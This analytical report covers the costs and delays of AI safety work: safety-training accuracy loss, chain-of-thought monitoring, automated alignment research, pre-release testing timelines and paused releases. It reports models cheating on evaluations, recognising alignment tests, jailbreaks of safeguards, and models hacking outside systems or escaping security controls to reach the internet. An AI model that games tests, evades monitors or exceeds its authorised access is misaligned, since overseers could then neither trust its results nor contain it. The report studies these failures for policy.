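The lowest weakness rate is also very uncertain, because it is based on a single serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The computing figures don't include the staff who built the system or the 1,700 hours people spent attacking it. The classifiers guard against users who want help with weapons but don't make the main model less likely to pursue harmful aims, so a developer worried about that would have to pay for other precautions as well.

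### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an openly available model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which they made and in which every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning. They then tested the models on mathematics and science, and on 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the training data.

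| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning with DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but lowered its accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. The fine-tuning took about 10 minutes on eight chips, or 15 minutes with SafeChain, so nearly all of the drawback was lost accuracy rather than time.

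Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this order of training, but their recipe was too crude to support that. They trained on the same 1,000 examples five times without mixing in any mathematics, and the identical short reasoning in DirectRefusal may have taught the model to think less. Results also varied between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one percentage point on a hard science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on the same test and became slightly more harmful. SafeChain's creators had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests.

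Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, such as freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. To try to preserve general ability, *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check. A review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that such methods reduced the loss but still left a slight one.

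A performance loss can be converted into a delay if the rate of progress on the same scale is known. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best models gain about 14 points a year. A precaution that lowered a frontier model's score by one point would therefore delay it by about 26 days. Huang and colleagues' results can't be converted this way because their scores aren't on this scale. A frontier developer can also spend far more effort than they did on preserving a model's abilities.

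### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can use a second model to read a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning, and flag bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning works much better than watching only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

A developer can therefore run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model has about the same ability when used this way and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. If the switch doubled the computing needed for a service (an invented figure), it would take about nine months of growth in chip supply to meet the extra demand. A developer could limit the extra computing by switching only for tasks where an unnoticed mistake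 would be most harmful.

Developers may also have to give up some ways of saving computing to keep a model's reasoning readable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, write that training a model to compress its reasoning can make what it writes a less reliable guide to what it does. They propose an extra stage of training that strengthens the connection between the reasoning and the final output. In three models with deliberately damaged reasoning, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability. If it also works on frontier models, a developer could do part of the extra computing once, during training, instead of for every answer.

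OpenAI's paper *Monitoring monitorability* found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. So for now, developers may get much of this safeguard as a by-product of making models reason.

### When safety work improves the product

The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human feedback. According to Leike, the first version scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. Raters still strongly preferred InstructGPT. On average, they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model was given examples to imitate.

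Leike treats this as a negative tax, though he notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might block legitimate requests. He roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing its data and code. He warns that the saving won't last, because models that can do work too hard for people to judge will need new methods.

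Similarly, in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, training on human feedback improved the abilities of large models but weakened some abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

More recent evidence is mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, and attributes their safety to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. But the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Reasoning probably helps a model apply safety rules it has already learned, but does little for one that hasn't learned them. The Huawei result is also evidence that capability can improve safety, not that safety work improves capability.

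### Would developers do it anyway?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) builds a strategy on these examples. It assumes that commercial pressure for more capable AI is too strong to resist. That pressure would spread a safety method that also makes AI more capable, even to developers who care little about safety. Human feedback has already spread this way to all the leading laboratories. In the best imaginable case, researchers would find a method that removes the risk of extinction and is so useful that nobody could compete without it.

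One commenter replied that raters giving human feedback reward both helpful and harmless answers. The commenter expected that a model trained only for helpfulness would be at least as capable and would refuse fewer requests. In that case, training for harmlessness would still be a tax. Another argued that even if 90% of safety methods made up for the resources they used, the other 10% would still be a tax. Safety work is also a tax if the laboratory could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere.

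These replies are largely right about a race, because safety work sets a careful developer back only if a careless rival skips it. A careless rival would still use human feedback, but may skip the classifiers and the more compute-intensive readable reasoning. The authors answered that some alignment methods might be the most efficient way to improve certain abilities. That is possible, and each such method would make the whole field safer without any agreement among developers. They also accepted a third commenter's point that safety research can make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

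### Safety research done by AI

According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between developers finding ways to bear the alignment tax, for example by coordinating, and researchers reducing it. Automating safety research is an attempt to reduce it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that, with very little human help, fine-tunes other models to remove faults such as flattery and political bias.

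In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models that showed them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

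The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had not been optimising for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

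The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their ideas after seeing results, and because Chen and colleagues picked the best of roughly 150 automated methods, which exaggerates that method's score. But the agents' work was cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

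The results don't quite support Anthropic's claim that the methods worked without degrading capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. Yet instruction-following fell for all ten of the chosen methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But drops in all ten are hard to explain by chance, so the agents probably saved researchers time with methods that still reduced performance somewhat.

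Another experiment was closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If an audit score were all that mattered, a developer could do much of this work in a few days.

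However, an agent can only improve what people can measure. In its review of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." An agent working to improve those audit scores would have had no reason to fix the problem. Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

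Automation will also speed up capability research, so careful developers may fall just as far behind even if safety work takes fewer resources. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback is easier to get in capability research. Some faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days. An automated researcher can try hundreds of ideas when each attempt takes 30 minutes of training. If each attempt needed a three-day run to reveal the fault, 50 attempts in sequence would take 150 days.

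## How long testing takes before a release

Some kinds of test delay a release more than others. Testers can run some tests on partly trained versions of the model, and developers can speed some up by paying for more chips or staff. Developers publish few of these details, so parts of the table below are inferences from how the tests work.

| Kind of test | Known length | Can it start before training ends? | Does more money shorten it? |
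|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Up to several days for one run | Yes, on earlier versions | Yes, but not below the length of the longest run |
| Experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour | Hours to months | Yes, on earlier versions | Yes, if enough experts are available |
| Trials with human participants | Eight weeks for the largest biology trial, with results six months later | Only with an older model or version | Very little |
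| Outside evaluators | Three working days to three weeks in most published cases | Yes, if the developer gives access | Partly |
| Fixes and retests | Rarely published | Not for the final version | Partly |

### Automated tests and expert attackers

In an automated test, a program gives the model a set of tasks and marks the results. The developer can run many tasks at once, so more chips shorten the test. A single long task is harder to split up, because later steps depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 spent several days at a time searching widely used software for security flaws.

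Automated tests also stop being useful as models improve. GPT-5.5 did so well on one set of hacking puzzles that OpenAI didn't run them on the more powerful Pro version. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added two new benchmarks to its cybersecurity tests. Developers can prepare new tests while the next model is still in training.

Developers also pay experts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, a practice called red-teaming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside experts tested successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, about ten weeks into this testing and six weeks before it ended.

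The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, needed only six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. It is much harder to decide how long experts should search before concluding that no such jailbreak exists. A developer can pay more experts to search at the same time, but only if it can find enough people with the right skills.

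### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Some tests take weeks however much a developer spends. Written questions are a poor way to test whether a model would help a beginner make a dangerous virus, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. A more direct test is to compare beginners who are given the model with beginners who aren't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

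The study randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

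Only four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but the gap was just small enough that it could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimate from all the tasks combined that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't show whether AI helped modestly or not at all.

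The trial took eight weeks mainly because growing cells and learning laboratory techniques take time. Participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer before they could attempt to produce a virus. They had no training in the techniques and had to learn from failed attempts. More money would have paid for more participants and laboratory space, which would have made the result more precise, but it would not have made the cells grow faster.

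Eight weeks may even have been too short. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or more time.

Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing new models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they used older models for most of the trial. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from frontier models.

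The trial didn't delay any release, because it used models that were already public. If a developer had to complete a similar trial on every finished model before releasing it, the wait would be at least eight weeks, which is longer than all the safety work in the earlier example of a 26-week race. A developer could instead run the trial on its previous model and estimate how much more the new one would help. That wouldn't delay the release, but the estimate would be least reliable when the new model is a big improvement, which is when the developer most needs it.

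### How long outside testers get

Outside testers depend on the developer for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that one to three weeks is often only enough time to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools. In that time, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

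miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have published. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so some entries may contain mistakes.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
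| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
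| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks. None of these testing periods reaches 20 business days, although METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The periods also haven't steadily shortened. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5, but two or three weeks with later OpenAI models. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models, however, fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6.

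Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, received an early version of Opus 4.6 only 12 days before Anthropic launched the model. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

The table has no Google models because miclchen found only one figure for the company, "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the organisations that carried them out. Many other models had outside testing of unknown length, so the times in the table may not be typical of the industry.

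More staff can make up for some of the missing time. Charnock and colleagues assume that a tester's staff stays the same size, so in their comparison a longer period also means more hours of expert work. Twice as many people could do some of that work in half the time, but not the parts that depend on earlier results. Longer access also creates problems for the developer. Its staff have to supervise the testers, the release may have to wait, and the model may change so much during the four weeks that the testers assess a version nobody will use.

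A short test can also be enough if the model is only a small step beyond one testers already know. Before testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had concluded that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were very unlikely to produce an AI that could automate AI research or survive and spread by itself. METR could then focus on whether the new model broke the trend.

Some outside reviews now come too late to prevent a release, because they take place after it or separately from it. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the launch. METR's *Featured Research* dates its wider report on frontier risks in February and March 2026 to 19 May, and METR scheduled a second such exercise for August to October.

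Embedded assessments could cover things that pre-release tests usually miss. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not given testers access to developers' live internal systems. Testers therefore find it hard to judge whether a company's safeguards and working practices are good enough.

### Fixes and retests

Retesting after a late repair can't start until the repaired version exists. More money helps if it keeps testers ready to start, but they still need a version of the model that has stopped changing.

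The retesting of GPT-5.5 was incomplete. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI found a jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns, but this doesn't show whether UK AISI's jailbreak, or a variation of it, would still have worked.

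SecureBio also tested versions that differed slightly from the released model. It planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences. Repeating tests should take much less time than designing them, so a developer that skips this step may save only a few days.

### Longer tasks need longer tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

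To measure this limit, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Even if the limit doubles only every seven months, the tasks have to become four times as long within 14 months. Someone has to write them, check that they work and find out how long a person takes to do them. METR can do this between releases, but if the tasks aren't ready when a model arrives, a few extra days of access won't be enough to create them.

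METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

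METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and the highest is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. After leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated, METR had no data for several of the informative long tasks. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. More time with the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped much, because the model could have cheated on them again.

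Long tasks also take longer to run. A model that works ten times as fast as a person would need 27 hours for a 270-hour task. If the test turned out to have a bug, the tester would have to fix it and wait another 27 hours.

Stopping an attempt early can make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so UK AISI judged that a higher limit would have produced better results.

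Tests may also need to become more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 22% of samples, compared with 17% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 12% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. METR thinks that no traditional test before release can establish whether a model has merely learned to avoid being caught, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

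### Reports of shorter testing

OpenAI is the company most often accused of cutting its tests short. It started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report, puts GPT-4's testing period at six months.

The 2024 release of GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. An anonymous source told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

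A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough for the tests, though the timing was "squeezed." The team had practised in the preceding weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but promised to allow more time in future.

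The Financial Times report suggested that testing had become shorter still. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the report's main finding was that OpenAI used to allow months for safety tests and now allowed days. City AM adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one who called this reckless. When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, a reply that did not settle how long the tests took.

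Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also criticised OpenAI for launching its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the tool's safety report. This was a failure of openness, but it doesn't prove that the tests were unfinished, since OpenAI could have completed them before the launch and published the report late.

A single figure for how long GPT-4o was tested can be misleading. Testing took one week counting only the Preparedness Framework evaluations, or about ten weeks including outside experts' work before the launch. Practice runs made the final week more productive, but employees still complained that it was rushed. An early start and good preparation therefore don't rule out haste, and neither does automation, because it can replace only some of the weeks of human work.

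For the same reason, the fall from six months to days doesn't measure how much less careful OpenAI became. The six months probably included work on early versions of GPT-4, and the days may refer only to tests of nearly finished models. The testers' complaints are better evidence of haste than the figures, because the testers knew what they had been unable to do. But they were anonymous, and the people most worried about a schedule are the most likely to talk to a journalist.

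The end of the testing period can be unclear too. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the American government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It published a fuller report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. Testing during those 13 days would count as pre-release testing for the general public but not for the partners.

To work out how much testing delayed a release, outsiders would need to know when testers received the final version, when they finished and what else the developer still had to do. Published dates rarely show all of this. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days and finished on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the date on the system card. OpenAI may have spent those two weeks responding to test results, or it may have been preparing to serve customers, in which case SecureBio's testing may not have delayed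 the release.

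## Releases and training runs held back for safety

Developers sometimes postpone a release or a training run and give safety or security as the reason. These postponements are more direct evidence than testing schedules that caution slows a project, because the developer says it would otherwise have gone ahead. In an early case, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 from the public for almost nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse.

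By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all announced that they had held back releases or training runs for safety. The companies rarely publish proof of the dates, so the last column of the table below is an inference about what outsiders could observe.

| What the developer held | Planned date, or start of the hold | Length | Stated reason | What continued | What outsiders could confirm |
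|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of the first Claude | Summer 2022 | About six months | Doubts about its safety | Internal testing | Only the later release |
| Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Almost a week | Possible help with biological weapons | Testing | Only the release date |
| OpenAI: release of its open-weight model | Week of 14 July 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests | Sale of other models | Both dates |
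| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | About four months | Skill at hacking | Use by selected partners | The lack of public access, from April |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for release | August 2026 | Two weeks | Its models' attack on Hugging Face | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI: largest planned run of reinforcement learning | August 2026 | Until 28 August | The same attack | As above | Nothing directly |
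| Anthropic: riskier training environments | August 2026 | Several weeks | Its models' unauthorised actions | Other training | Nothing directly |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Unknown | Unknown | Safety and security | Unknown | Only the later release |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Late September 2026 | End unknown | A model's unauthorised internet access | Work on weaker models | Nothing directly |
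| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved, no new date | Failure to stay within authorised limits | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | The absence of a release |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November 2026 | At least six weeks | Higher standards of security and alignment | Smaller-scale research | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Unknown | Until safeguards improve | Weak detection of misuse | Sale of other models | The absence of a release |
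| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Unknown | Unknown | More testing and monitoring | Limited internal use | Nothing directly |

### Holding back a finished model

A reassuring test result can end a hold quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes heavy pressure to go ahead. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

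OpenAI's hold in the summer of 2025 involved an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. On 11 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed a launch due the following week so that the company could run more safety tests, noting that it couldn't take the model back after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. This hold is unusually easy to verify because Altman had announced the planned launch week in advance. But he had already delayed the launch in June because of an unexpected research result, so safety accounts for only part of the wait.

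Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic publicly judged too risky for general release, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Anthropic reported that the model had found unknown flaws in major software, including some that were decades old, and had exploited some of them. ARI, an American AI policy group, writes that Anthropic instead gave the model to dozens of partners through Project Glasswing. Senior financial officials called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

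Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later saying that the hold lasted from February to June 2026, so outsiders learned of it about two months after it began. Despite the hold, an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

Less is public about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, mentioned it in September 2026 while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. In August, a Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Zuckerberg may have had that incident in mind, but that is a guess.

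OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, shortly before its planned October release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) gives the more specific reason that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU.

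A shelved model may never come out, because its successor can replace it. A month later, the blogger thezvi was waiting for version 6.2 of Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If OpenAI releases that version, it will have lost the time between October and the release, but part of that time would have passed between the two versions anyway.

### Pausing training after a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pauses can't have delayed that model's release for long.

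Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports more narrowly that Anthropic stopped certain hacking tests and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. This narrower account is probably more accurate, because it comes from a document Anthropic filed with the American stock market regulator.

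During the pause, Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers took on security tasks too. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

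OpenAI paused again in September, on a larger scale, when it stopped training its most powerful models. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), it did so after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead ties the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It doesn't appear to have announced when it resumed, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause lasted days or months.

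These pauses all followed security failures, and much of the time presumably went into repairs. They are therefore poor measurements of k, which represents how much safety slows a team down in the race model, because teams in that model take precautions before anything goes wrong. A developer that had isolated its test systems properly in the spring might have avoided a pause in August, in which case the precaution would have saved time.

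### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

By Anthropic's account, no incident prompted its next delay. Eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. But he also thought developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

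Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. He then listed steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, four of which involve waiting.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay would be 13 weeks if the run was planned for 1 November and started on 31 January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

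The second measure applies to models that Anthropic has already trained. The company paused the general release of some new frontier models, for no fixed length of time, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

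Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Restricting internal use can slow a developer more than delaying a release, because staff use new models to build the next ones.

The fourth measure is an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a future model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model.

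The 14-day rule delays progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers still have the previous model. If a new model would make their work 10% faster, 14 days without it would set them back by about 1.3 days, and 90 days by about 8. If the new model would double their speed, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay now but will cause much more if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, which is the situation Amodei designed it for.

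Johnson's article conflates these measures. It opens with a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model and gives its length as six weeks, but the six weeks apply to a different model, which Anthropic hadn't begun to pretrain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also leads with the release hold but describes the pretraining delay separately.

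### What Anthropic did with the time

Before the announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The second group is therefore about 2% of the staff, but probably a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

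Much of their work was meant to prevent theft. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own. The company was also working on alignment directly, by improving its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning environments and by checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

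Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this research would make up part of the lost time but far from all of it, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in Profile.

On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the American regulator before selling shares to the public. Among the risks to its business, Anthropic listed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

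Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November, which is probably right, since a run planned for November could already have been behind the October schedule. The descriptions differ slightly, because the S-1 mentions only protection against theft and Amodei also mentioned alignment. Hindustan Times describes a pause in training already under way, but Anthropic described a run that hadn't begun.

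### How the delays compare with the leads

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI has found that the median time a model spends at the top of its capabilities index is about seven weeks. It has also found that open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The table compares these gaps with the pretraining delay and with the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos.

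| Gap | Length | Six weeks as a share of it | Four months as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
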